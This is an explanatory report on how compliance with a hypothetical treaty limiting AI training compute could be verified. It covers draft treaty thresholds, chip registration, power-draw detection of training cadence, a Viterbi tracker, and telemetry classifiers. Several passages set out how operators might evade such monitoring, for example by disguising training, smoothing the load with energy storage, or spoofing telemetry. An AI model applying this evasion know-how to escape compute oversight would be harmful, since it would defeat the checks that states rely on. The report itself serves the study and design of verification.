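# Verifying an AI-Development Treaty: Sensor Alerts, False Alarms and Challenge Inspections

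## What an AI-development treaty would limit and how compliance would be checked

An AI-development treaty would be an agreement between states to limit how powerful an AI model anyone may build. No such treaty exists, but researchers have drafted several. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is built, so the drafts mostly limit the amount of computation used to build it instead. Computation on the scale they restrict requires specialised chips, a lot of electricity and large buildings, all of which outsiders might be able to count or measure.

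The chips, called accelerators, do two kinds of work. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference runs a finished model to answer requests. A treaty would restrict training and mostly leave inference alone, but the same accelerators can do both, so inspectors cannot tell which is happening by counting the chips in a building. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetical step such as an addition or a multiplication.

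The operator is whoever runs a monitored data centre. The verifier is the state or international body that checks compliance without taking the operator's word for it. Declared work is the computing that the operator has told the verifier the site performs, and the verifier checks the site against it. Prohibited training is a training run that the treaty bans outright, or one that the operator should have declared and did not. National technical means is the arms-control term for ways that states can watch each other without cooperation, such as satellites, intercepted communications and remote sensors.

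### The most detailed draft

Aaron Scher and colleagues published the fullest draft agreement in November 2025, with a commentary on each article. It is meant to prevent anyone from creating artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would ban every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Models that already existed when the agreement took effect would have a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP of further training, because the parameters of many such models are public. A treaty can't recall those parameters, but it can still forbid large modifications. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would be legal if they were monitored and used only methods from an approved list.

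The draft defines a "training run" as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including initial training, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The total is the number of operations in the number format actually used or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so an operator cannot reduce the count by using lower-precision arithmetic.

These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by the drafters' count between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. The drafters wanted a margin because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability roughly threefold every year, and they describe their figures as best guesses. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, only four of which name a threshold. Scher and colleagues set the lowest ban, at 10²⁴ FLOP. Ananthi Al Ramiah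 and colleagues put theirs at 10²⁵, while Andrea Miotti and colleagues and, separately, Anthony Aguirre chose 10²⁷, a thousand times the Scher figure.

The draft also requires states to register their chips, because a training ban would be hard to enforce if nobody knew where the chips were. The rule covers any linked set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia accelerator. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each state would have to move all such clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of their location, type, number, serial numbers and interconnections. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until someone certified their destruction. The threshold was set at 16 partly because, under favourable assumptions, 16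 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so an owner who stayed below it could not practically finish a banned run.

At the registered sites, states would accept continuous verification of what the chips are doing. The draft lists several methods: in-person inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, mechanisms on the chips themselves, the operator's declarations, and re-running some of the declared work to check those declarations. If these methods cannot give enough assurance, the hardware must be turned off, and someone must check that it stays off. On paper, this puts the burden on the operator, because the hardware must be shut down if the verifier cannot rule out a violation, even without proof of one. The website If Anyone Builds It carries nearly the same article.

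A Coalition Technical Body, under a Director-General with a four-year term, would choose the methods and coordinate the monitoring. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council above it, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. A shutdown order against an American or Chinese data centre would therefore seem to need the host country's consent. The draft also lets the technical body use more automated monitoring at sensitive sites and give foreign inspectors less physical access. That is probably a political necessity, but it means the technical body would rely most on sensors at the sites where its inspectors are least able to check for themselves.

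The drafters do not expect measurements from outside a data centre to be enough. For reasonable assurance, they want a combination that includes cameras, on-chip mechanisms and people inside the building. They compare the clues from power draw, heat and bandwidth to those available under the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors at the gates of former missile plants could weigh departing vehicles, and in some cases x-ray them, but could not enter the plants.

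### Ways of checking

A year before the draft, one of its authors co-wrote a survey of the available methods, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). The survey covers three tasks: locating AI chips, showing that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that a safety evaluation tested the right model. For the training task, it describes a method called compute accounting. The operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, and the verifier tests the registry, for instance by re-running parts of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the chip-hours still unverified are too few for a violation.

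They also see promise in a cruder method, in which an operator wires chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones leading out. The slow links could carry the text of a chatbot's answers but not gradients, the corrections that chips must keep exchanging during training.

The survey expected that it would be difficult to classify a chip's work from its power consumption when a well-resourced state is trying to deceive the verifier, though temporary access to the operator's code might make it feasible. Most of the methods it covered still needed years of research, so it proposed using physical access, which can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

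Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks. A verifier has to establish that declared computing is what the operator claims and follows the rules, and that no undeclared computing takes place in known or hidden data centres. The paper proposes six layers of verification, each meant, in its full form, to be sufficient on its own, so that if one fails, the others still work.

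1. Security features inside the chip log what it runs, for confidential analysis. They offer the clearest view of all, but the verifier has to trust the chip and its suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing.
2. Network taps, devices that both sides have vetted, intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Some versions could fit existing hardware; the strongest need new hardware around the chip.
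3. Analogue sensors such as power meters estimate how much computing took place in total, while trusted computers re-run parts of the declared work to confirm that it is genuine. Existing sites could add the sensors, but some of the analysis remains unsolved.
4. Whistleblower programmes give staff a protected way to report violations. They are simple and nearly ready to use, and their success depends on how many people are in on the secret and how loyal they are.
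5. Interviews with personnel may turn up inconsistencies between accounts. They have plenty of precedent, and a good liar can defeat them.
6. National intelligence agencies can look for violations by human, cyber and signals intelligence, possibly without the other state's consent. Third parties find such evidence hard to check.

Baker and colleagues think that states could set up the last three with relatively little preparation. They think the technical layers would probably remain possible to circumvent until research makes substantial progress.

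The third layer has nevertheless attracted several studies in 2026, mainly because the verifier can own the measuring equipment. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) points out that chip logs and interviews require the verifier to trust hardware or people under the operator's control. It puts network taps in the same category, which fits a little awkwardly with the mutually vetted devices of the six-layer scheme. With power monitoring, the verifier can bring its own meter, clamp it around an input cable and secure it against tampering. A companion paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), describes the readings as arriving without passing through any silicon or software that the operator controls. Power is also physically tied to what the treaty limits, since every operation uses energy.

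Even a trustworthy reading may not reveal hidden computation. In simulation, the method in the first of these papers caught at least 96% of training runs that nobody tried to hide, but the second paper found that power data alone put only a weak limit on how much computation could be hidden. Besides a meter, the third layer needs somebody to confirm that the declared work really ran. This may help explain why proposals rely on people more than on meters. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site that the inspected state has agreed in advance to accept. Four include sensors or other devices outside the chip.

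### Where politics stands in December 2026

No treaty limiting AI training is in force. The nearest thing in the United States is a one-page accord that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads of six companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company is to have internal controls, an internal team to check that they work, an outside auditor and a board committee to receive the reports. The accord is voluntary and gives no state a way to check on another. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported that it has no penalties or enforcement mechanism and leaves open who picks the auditors and what standards they apply. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves".

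The Paris Call of 9 November has more governments behind it. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promise a shared framework for evaluating advanced models, better exchange of information and early-warning systems. They set no common limits on training, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency's announcement contained no timetable or sanctions. Neither the United States nor China was among the first signers, and the Scher draft has no Executive Council without those two states.

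The United Nations' AI bodies have so far been advisory. The General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments in August 2025, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026). On 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres went further and asked member states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. Such oversight would need some form of verification, but the framework could easily stop well short of a ban on large training runs. Industry leaders, like governments, are divided. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reported that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX were among those urging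 a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta were among those who wanted to continue at full speed.

### An example site

As a hypothetical example, a data centre draws 100 megawatts and holds 70,000 accelerators, and its operator has declared it for inference only. These proportions are realistic. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so 70,000 would draw about 70, leaving 30 for cooling and for chips that use more power.

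The table shows how long this site would need to break the rules. It uses the assumptions behind the draft's sixteen-chip rule (8-bit arithmetic, chips running at half their peak speed) and counts each accelerator as one H100. In the last column, the operator diverts only 700 chips, one in a hundred, and leaves the rest on legitimate inference.

| Training total | Role in the proposals | Whole site | 700 chips |
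|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Monitoring begins (Scher draft) | 2.4 minutes | 4 hours |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on further training of older models (Scher draft) | 24 minutes | 40 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban (Scher draft) | 4 hours | 17 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | 40 hours | 5.5 months |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Ban (Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre) | 5.5 months | 46 years |

These times are idealised. Coordinating so many chips would slow a real run, though newer accelerators would recover some of the lost speed. The times still differ enormously, so how quickly inspectors must arrive depends on the treaty's threshold. A team that arrives after three weeks would interrupt a run that has barely started if the ban is at 10²⁷ FLOP, but would find the run already finished if the ban is at 10²⁴, even if the operator used one chip in a hundred. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers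 to oversee thousands of chips in use for several months, which suits the higher thresholds much better than the lowest one. The 700-chip run would also be hard to detect with a meter on the site's main supply, because training would account for only about one megawatt in a hundred.

If the verifier's meter picks up a pattern in the power draw that inference should not produce, software scores the pattern, and a score above a set threshold raises an alert. The alert shows a departure from what the verifier expected, but does not yet show a violation. Analysts have to consider innocent explanations, which might include a failed cooling pump or a faulty sensor. If they remain suspicious, the verifier can request a challenge inspection. The inspectors then need access to the building, which the host state, and in particular its military, may be slow to grant. They cannot reach a finding until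 they are inside, and they must base it on whatever the operator has not moved, switched off or erased since the meter picked up the pattern.

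## How a training run shows in a data centre's power draw

A training run repeats a short cycle called an iteration. Each accelerator runs its own portion of the training data through the model and computes gradients, or corrections to the model, from it. The accelerators then combine their gradients over the network, so that every copy of the model gets the same update, and start on the next portion.

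The two phases of an iteration draw very different amounts of power. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia report in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025) that an accelerator runs close to its maximum rated power while it computes and can fall close to its idle power during the exchange. One accelerator's swings would not affect a building's electricity supply, but the swings of thousands do, because all the accelerators in a job change phase together. None can start the next iteration until the slowest has finished the current one. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) explains that the communication software enforces this barrier.

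Ordinary cloud computing has no such rhythm, because a cloud data centre runs millions of small jobs that start at different moments. Its total draw changes slowly, over minutes or hours. Large training clusters, by contrast, may shed 80–95% of their load in a fraction of a second, every few seconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing the swings from training. Other estimates of the drop are much smaller. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, use an average of 30%. The two figures may be compatible, since the higher one describes what large clusters can do and the lower one a typical iteration, but the range is wide for something a verifier would be trying to measure.

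Even the lower figure, a 30% drop, is a large change in absolute terms. If all 70,000 accelerators at the example site worked on one training run and together drew 70 megawatts, the site's demand would fall by about 21 megawatts and recover roughly once a second. A run on 700 accelerators would change demand on the same 100-megawatt supply by about 0.2 megawatts.

### Cadence and noise

A run's cadence is the rate at which the cycle repeats. One cycle per second is one hertz (Hz), and one cycle every two seconds is 0.5 Hz. A spectrum shows how much of a signal's fluctuation happens at each frequency. A regular cycle appears in it as a narrow peak, which engineers call a line, while irregular fluctuations form a broad hump.

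In production recordings, Choukse and colleagues found the fluctuation concentrated between 0.2 and 3 Hz. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) compares one of their recordings, from a rack in a job that spanned many machines, with six recordings of single machines fine-tuning a model. The rack had 30% of its variance between 0.2 and 1 Hz, while the single machines had under 4%. We would expect this difference if the signal comes from synchronising many machines. However, the comparison uses very little data. The rack recording lasts 152 seconds, and the researchers had to digitise it from a published graph. Kimpson and colleagues found a similarly weak signal in a single Nvidia A100, where the cadence changed a draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts.

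The rhythm has also appeared on a real grid. Dominion, a utility in Virginia, found what looked like power swings at about 0.40 Hz in a year of recordings, and at first took them for a stability problem. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) attributes them to a data-centre workload cycling between high and low power. The paper does not link the swings to a particular training run, but the case shows that a workload's rhythm can pass through a facility's power supplies and transformers and be recorded outside.

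Inference draws power less regularly than training. An accelerator that serves a chatbot switches between reading prompts, which briefly takes a lot of power, writing answers, which takes less, and waiting. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) models a whole site's inference load from these states. Users send requests at unpredictable times, and the serving software changes the mix of requests at every step, so the machines' power draw has no shared rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues therefore simulate inference as noise spread between 0.1 and 4 Hz, with random pulses for incoming prompts. They deliberately made the fluctuations large. At the relevant frequencies, their simulated inference fluctuates more than training does, but its spectrum has only about a tenth of the contrast of training's.

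### Following a line that moves

Looking for a tall peak in the spectrum of the whole recording will find a line only if the iterations repeat at a steady rate. In a real run, every iteration waits for the slowest accelerator, so one overheating chip or congested network link slows the whole job. Such faults can cut throughput by tens of percent, for tens of seconds to hours. The line's frequency then shifts during the recording, which spreads the line across the spectrum until there is no clear peak.

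The detector that Kimpson and colleagues published in October 2026 tracks the line as its frequency drifts. They call it a Viterbi tracker, after the algorithm it uses, and they borrowed the technique from passive sonar and searches for gravitational waves.

The software takes 300 seconds of readings from the verifier's meter, subtracts their average, and cuts the result into 16-second frames. Each frame starts eight seconds after the one before, which gives 36 overlapping frames. The software then computes a spectrum for each frame. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies that are 1/16 Hz apart, so the search range of 0.3 to 1.7 Hz divides into 23 steps.

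Next, the software compares each step with the rest of its own frame:

$$L_{k,j} = \ln S_{k,j} - \ln \tilde{S}_j$$

Here $S_{k,j}$ is the strength of the fluctuation at frequency step $k$ in frame $j$, and $\tilde{S}_j$ is the median strength across all 23 steps in that frame. The contrast, $L_{k,j}$, is 0 when the step is typical of its frame and 3 when its strength is about 20 times the median. Without this normalisation, a slow change in the site's overall power could look like a line.

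The last stage is to find the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency step in each. Its score is

$$V = \frac{1}{N}\,\max_{k_1,\dots,k_N}\left[\,\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_{k_j,j} \;-\; \lambda \sum_{j=2}^{N} \left|k_j - k_{j-1}\right|\,\right]$$

$N$ is the number of frames, 36 for a 300-second recording. $k_j$ is the frequency step that the path occupies in frame $j$, so the first sum adds up the contrast along the path. The second sum counts the steps the path moves up or down between consecutive frames, and $\lambda$, which Kimpson and colleagues set to 1, is the penalty for each step. "Max" means that $V$ is the score of the best possible path. Dividing by $N$ makes recordings of different lengths comparable.

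In a made-up example, a line has contrasts of 3.0, 2.8 and 3.1 in three successive frames and moves by one step along the way. The contrasts add up to 8.9, the penalty for the move is 1, and the score is 7.9 divided by 3, or about 2.6. Noise also has a strongest step in every frame, but that step usually changes from frame to frame, so the penalties on a path through all these peaks cancel its gain in contrast. There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths through 36 frames, but the algorithm finds the exact best one without listing them, because it only has to keep the best path to each of the 23 steps at each frame.

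Even a recording of pure noise has a best path, so the verifier needs a threshold score. In the simulations, this threshold was about 0.91, which corresponds to a path averaging roughly two and a half times the median strength after penalties. An example recording of inference scored 0.73, below the threshold.

### How well it worked in simulation

Kimpson and colleagues tested the tracker on simulated power, because measurements of whole facilities are proprietary. They simulated training runs with Ko and Zhu's model. Each run has a base cadence between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz, and its iterations vary in length by about 10%. The compute phase fills 55–80% of an iteration. They then added the slow drift to the simulated power.

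At each simulated site, one dominant job used nine-tenths of the AI power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs shared the rest. The dominant job was training in 200 recordings and inference in another 200. Because the small jobs ran in both cases, the tracker could not succeed just by detecting training somewhere on the site.

The threshold wrongly flagged two of the 200 inference recordings (1%) as training. With so few false alarms, the true rate could easily be three times higher or lower. At the same threshold, the tracker found every training run when the cadence drifted with a standard deviation of up to 0.4 Hz, 99% of them at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz, which is as large as the fastest cadence in the study.

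The fixed-frequency tests did far worse. One, which looks for a peak in the ordinary spectrum, found 98% of runs when there was no drift, but only 59% at a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz. Another standard test never found more than 3% of runs, because it needs the cycle to keep exact time throughout and even the normal variation between iterations prevents that.

For comparison, Kimpson and colleagues built an idealised test that uses the exact average spectrum of both kinds of site, which no real verifier would have. It detected every run at every level of drift, so the tracker is at most four percentage points worse than a near-optimal detector. The perfect score also means that training and inference are easy to tell apart in this simulation. Whether the same is true in a real building is an open question.

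### The minimum meter

The verifier chooses the meter, which need only take two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

A meter that takes readings too rarely misses the cycle. At one reading a second the tracker found 33% of runs, and at one every two seconds it did no better than chance. Averaging over too long a period also hides the cycle. If each reading is the mean over one second and the cycle also takes one second, every reading covers one whole high phase and one whole low phase, so all the readings come out the same. With one-second averaging the tracker found only 32% of runs, even at 20 readings a second.

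Two readings a second is only just enough. At that rate, a meter can properly represent only cadences below 1 Hz. Faster cadences show up as slower ones, much as a wheel in an old film can seem to turn backwards, but the tracker detects the false line just as well. Many meters filter out fast fluctuations to prevent this, and a meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range.

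Ordinary metering is far too slow for the tracker. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* used half-hourly readings that the network operator takes at 96 British data-centre sites. These can show a site filling up with new hardware, but each one averages about 1,800 cycles of a pattern that repeats every second. *Data Center Developments for Flexible Generation Dispatch*, by Fischer, Alden and colleagues, drew on more than 1,400 public power curves from racks that were training models, with ripples of up to 16%. Those curves have one reading a second, which is also too slow.

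*Dataset of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) contains faster recordings, with five and ten readings a second, of training and inference on a supercomputer at a US national laboratory. However, its profiles of whole facilities are modelled, so the dataset can't replace a recording at a site's main supply. Cheerla notes that grid operators already use recorders that report 30 or 60 times a second, so suitable instruments are available.

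### From five minutes to a day

A five-minute window covers only a small part of a training run, which may last for months. A day contains 288 such windows, so at a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, a compliant site would trigger about three false alarms a day. The verifier therefore needs a rule for combining the results from many windows into one verdict.

Kimpson and colleagues compare each window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows from compliant sites. The window's p-value, $p$, is the share of simulated windows that score at least as high, with a small correction so that it is never zero. They convert $p$ into $e = 1/(2\sqrt{p})$ and multiply the values of $e$ together as the windows come in. The verifier raises an alarm when the running product passes 1,000.

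The rule works like a series of fair bets that the site is training. At a compliant site, $p$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which makes the average value of $e$ exactly 1, so the verifier can expect to gain nothing from these bets. The chance that the product ever reaches 1,000 is then at most one in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. A window with $p$ at 0.5 multiplies the product by 0.71. A window that ranks above all 5,000 simulated windows multiplies it by 35, and two of those in a row are enough for an alarm, so an operator who made no attempt to hide training could be caught in ten minutes.

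In 2,000 simulated days at compliant sites, the rule gave three false alarms, which is consistent with a rate of one in 1,000. The guarantee assumes that the windows at a compliant site are independent. At a real site, a single persistent source of interference could raise the scores for weeks, so the verifier would have to calibrate the rule against that site's own record.

### Operators who try to hide

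Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways of disguising a run, at 46 settings in all, and assumed that the operator knows how the tracker works and what its threshold is. At 43 of the settings, the tracker still detected at least 95% of five-minute windows. The most effective disguise they found was a further variant that hid 73% of windows.

It did much worse over a whole day. The combined test flagged 44% of these runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% by the end of the day. More time would barely have helped, because 25 of the 200 runs would have escaped however long the test ran. The evidence against them did not build up on average.

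The disguise makes learning less efficient. The operator needed 93% more computation to bring the model to the same loss, the standard measure of its prediction errors. Retuning the training settings to suit the disguise reduced the extra computation to 81%. These figures come from a model with 30 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and nobody has measured the extra computation needed at the scale relevant to a treaty.

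It is also unclear whom a 93% overhead would deter. It would be a heavy burden for a company with competitors, but a government that had decided to break a treaty might well accept it. At the example site, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest proposed threshold for a ban, would take nearly eight hours instead of four. It would finish well before the end of the day, so the relevant detection rate at that threshold is between 75% and 87%.

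### What the simulations leave out

All of these detection rates come from simulated power draw. The training half of the simulation is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues constructed the inference half themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. They also assume that the cadence passes from the accelerators to the meter unchanged. Cheerla's review of 160 documents on the electrical behaviour of data centres and other large computing loads gives some reason for caution. It found no model of a specific facility that had passed a test against a measured disturbance it had not been fitted to. Those models mostly concern voltage faults rather than training cadences, but they also use a description of the equipment to predict what a meter outside the building will record.

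The tracker may also search too narrow a range of cadences. It covers 0.3 to 1.7 Hz, or cycles of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. Choukse and colleagues report that the time between drops in power varies with the size of the job, from a second or less to tens of seconds. Some of the largest runs, which a verifier would most want to catch, might therefore fall below the tracker's range even if the operator did nothing to hide them. The verifier could search lower frequencies too, but would need longer frames.

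The method also depends on synchronous training, because accelerators share a rhythm in their power draw only when they have to wait for one another. Asynchronous methods exist but currently tend to produce worse models. Choukse and colleagues nevertheless urge designers to explore less synchronous training for the sake of the grid, so the signal could weaken over the years for reasons unrelated to treaties.

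Small training runs on large sites are another gap in the evidence. In the main tests, training took up 90% of the AI load. Kimpson and colleagues tried shares as low as 20%, but they gave the freed power to other training and fine-tuning jobs rather than to inference. The tracker found all of those runs, but this is weak evidence that it would find a run using 700 of a site's 70,000 accelerators while the rest serve a chatbot. Even a correct detection shows only that something on the site follows a regular schedule, and some harmless loads do that too.

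Energy storage seems the most serious omission. Operators have good reasons to smooth their power swings, which can disturb the grid and even damage generator shafts. Cheerla reports that Southern Company, a US utility, already limits a site's fluctuations between 0.1 and 5 Hz to 10 megawatts. The 21-megawatt swing at the example site could break that limit, in which case the operator would have to smooth it even with nothing to hide.

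Choukse and colleagues describe two ways to smooth a training run's power draw. Nvidia's GB200 chips can hold their power above a set floor while idle. With the floor at 90% of rated power, this used 10.5% more energy in their simulation and still left some ripple. Energy storage in the racks could instead absorb power when the chips draw little and release it when they draw more, which wastes much less energy.

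Partial smoothing may not affect the tracker much. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated a power supply that suppressed half of the swing near the cadence, detection barely changed. Suppressing 90% or more near the middle of the range roughly halved detection. They did not model an energy store large enough to flatten the load completely, which would leave no signal for a meter at the site's main supply to detect. They propose putting a second meter between the store and the accelerators, or on the store itself, since it has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the store is inside the racks, though, the verifier's equipment has to go there too, and an operator may object to that much more strongly than to a clamp on an incoming cable.

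### How much computation the readings can rule out

A treaty limits the amount of computation in a training run, which the cadence of the power fluctuations does not reveal. This matters most at a site that is allowed to do some training, where the verifier expects a line in the spectrum and wants to know how large the run is. In their companion study, Kimpson and colleagues ask how much hidden computation could have taken place without contradicting the power readings. They use only the total energy, not the timing of the fluctuations.

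The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. At any moment $t$ the power draw is

$$P(t) = r(t)\,F(t) + P_0(t)$$

where $F(t)$ is the number of operations per second, $r(t)$ is the energy that each one uses, and $P_0(t)$ is everything else, such as idle power and cooling. The meter gives only $P(t)$. The same reading could mean a few expensive operations or many cheap ones. On an A100, the cost ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Most of this 25-fold range came from the number format, since 32-bit arithmetic uses far more energy than 8-bit. The values being multiplied made a further difference of almost a factor of two.

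Suppose that the verifier can at least confirm that the declared work ran, and that it ran in 16-bit arithmetic. The study then puts an upper limit on the hidden computation, as a share of what the machine could do in the declared format:

$$\beta(h) = \min\left[\,h\,\frac{r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}}}{r_{\text{hidden}}} + b,\;\; (1-h)\,\gamma\,\right]$$

In this formula, $h$ is the share of the machine's capacity used by the declared work. Each declared operation uses between $r_{\text{low}}$ and $r_{\text{high}}$ of energy, measured at 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, and $r_{\text{hidden}}$ is the least energy a hidden operation could use, 0.51 picojoules. The term $b$, about 0.26, allows for uncertainty about idle power. Hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work, and $\gamma$ is the ratio of the two speeds, here 2.

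The first expression in the brackets is the limit set by energy. It rises with $h$ because more declared work leaves more energy whose use is uncertain. The second is the limit set by time, which falls with $h$ because a busier machine has less time for other work. The two limits are equal when the declared work takes up 42% of capacity, where $\beta$ is 1.16. In the worst case, the readings cannot rule out more hidden work than the machine's full capacity in its declared format.

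That figure is pessimistic, because it combines the worst value of every unknown, and a real schedule may not be able to reach them all at once. But Kimpson and colleagues ran hidden work equal to 0.41 of capacity on a real card without using more energy than an honest run could have. The true worst case therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. They also calculated how far the upper limit would fall if the verifier knew more.

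| What the verifier knows or assumes (each row adds to those above) | Upper limit on hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and that the declared work ran in its declared format | 1.16 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as the language-model computation they measured | 0.071 |
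| Chips were in use throughout, which narrows the range of idle power | 0.059 |

The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 comes from an assumption about what a cheater would want to compute, which no instrument can confirm. All the numbers come from the built-in sensors of A100 cards. An external meter would also measure the power used by cooling and lost in the power supplies, which would make the limits looser, and the study gives no limits for a whole facility.

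If the tightest limit, 0.059 of capacity, carried over from one card to the whole building, it would still leave the equivalent of about 4,100 accelerators at the example site. These could finish a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about three days, but a 10²⁷ FLOP run would take nearly eight years. This kind of energy accounting could therefore help enforce the highest of the proposed thresholds but would be of little use for the lowest.

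Re-running the declared work helps only if the verifier knows what clock speed the operator's chips ran at, because voltage changes with clock speed and the energy per operation changes with voltage. Otherwise, the limit stays at about 1. A power meter does not show the clock speed, and no method of determining it is ready for use. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might detect it, since a circuit emits radio waves at the frequency at which it switches, but they have not yet tested this.

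## Measuring individual processors and comparing them with declared work

A meter on the example site's main supply could easily miss a training run on 700 of the site's 70,000 accelerators. On each of those 700, though, training would account for most of the power draw, so a verifier who could measure accelerators one at a time would not have to find a weak signal among the fluctuations of the other 69,300.

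Three studies published between June and November 2026 measured single accelerators or small groups of them. Two used a classifier, software that learns from labelled examples of training and other work and then sorts new recordings into the same categories. The third used a signature check, which learns only what the operator's declared work looks like and flags everything else.

### Learning what training looks like

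Recent Nvidia accelerators already report readings on their own operation. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier on nine of these readings, taken once a second. They cover how busy the processor and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and how much data flows in and out of the accelerator. None of them reveals a model's parameters or the data it processes.

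The dataset contains 1,404 runs on nine accelerator models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a large data-centre chip. Of these runs, 867 were training (421 of them disguised), 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as physics simulation and cryptocurrency mining. The software cuts each recording into 30-second windows and calculates 166 statistics for each window, such as averages, spreads and how regularly a reading repeats. A random forest then labels each window by combining the votes of 400 decision trees.

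The classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of windows from runs that were not used to fit it. It identified 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted it to data from eight accelerator models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy stayed above 99%.

A false-positive rate of 3.06% is still high for a large site. If the same rate held at the example site, the classifier would wrongly flag about 2,100 honestly used accelerators in any half-minute. The verifier could raise the threshold to reduce that number, but would then miss more training.

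Rahman and Tajdari argue that no disguise can remove the physical demands of training. Calculating the gradients takes about twice as much computation as running the model forwards, so training needs about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text. This difference is of limited help because the verifier does not know how much text the accelerator has processed, and a lot of inference can use as much energy as a little training.

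Readings from a single moment are not enough to distinguish training from other work either. On one accelerator model, 101 of 286 non-training set-ups had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range for training. The classifier therefore depends heavily on how the readings change over time.

To test the classifier against disguised training, Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds of designing disguises and retraining the classifier on them. It caught every kind of disguise it had been trained on. They also tested it on each of the 20 kinds after leaving that kind out of its training. In these tests, accuracy averaged 92.2% across all 20 kinds and 95.2% across the 18 designed without inside knowledge of the classifier. Accuracy was 87% and 43% for the two kinds designed with inside knowledge, and 59% for one of the other 18.

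Disguises that spread training over several accelerators were the easiest to spot, and at least 99.6% were detected. This is encouraging because a training run large enough to concern a treaty needs many accelerators, but the experiments used at most eight, all in one machine.

### Why the verifier should own the probe

All of these results assume that the readings are genuine, but the readings reach the verifier through software on a machine that the operator controls. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that such software could report invented values or replay old ones. A better classifier would not help, because it would be analysing false data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that users can also reset chips' internal performance counters, and proposes secure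 meters that users could not alter.

Rahman and Tajdari accept this limitation. Their method needs a protected path for the readings, signed transmissions to the verifier, and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. According to Kimpson and colleagues, the tamper-resistant paths and firmware it needs do not exist yet. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, look instead for timing and memory signals that might remain useful when neither the accelerator nor its host machine can be trusted, but their tests still have to run on the operator's hardware.

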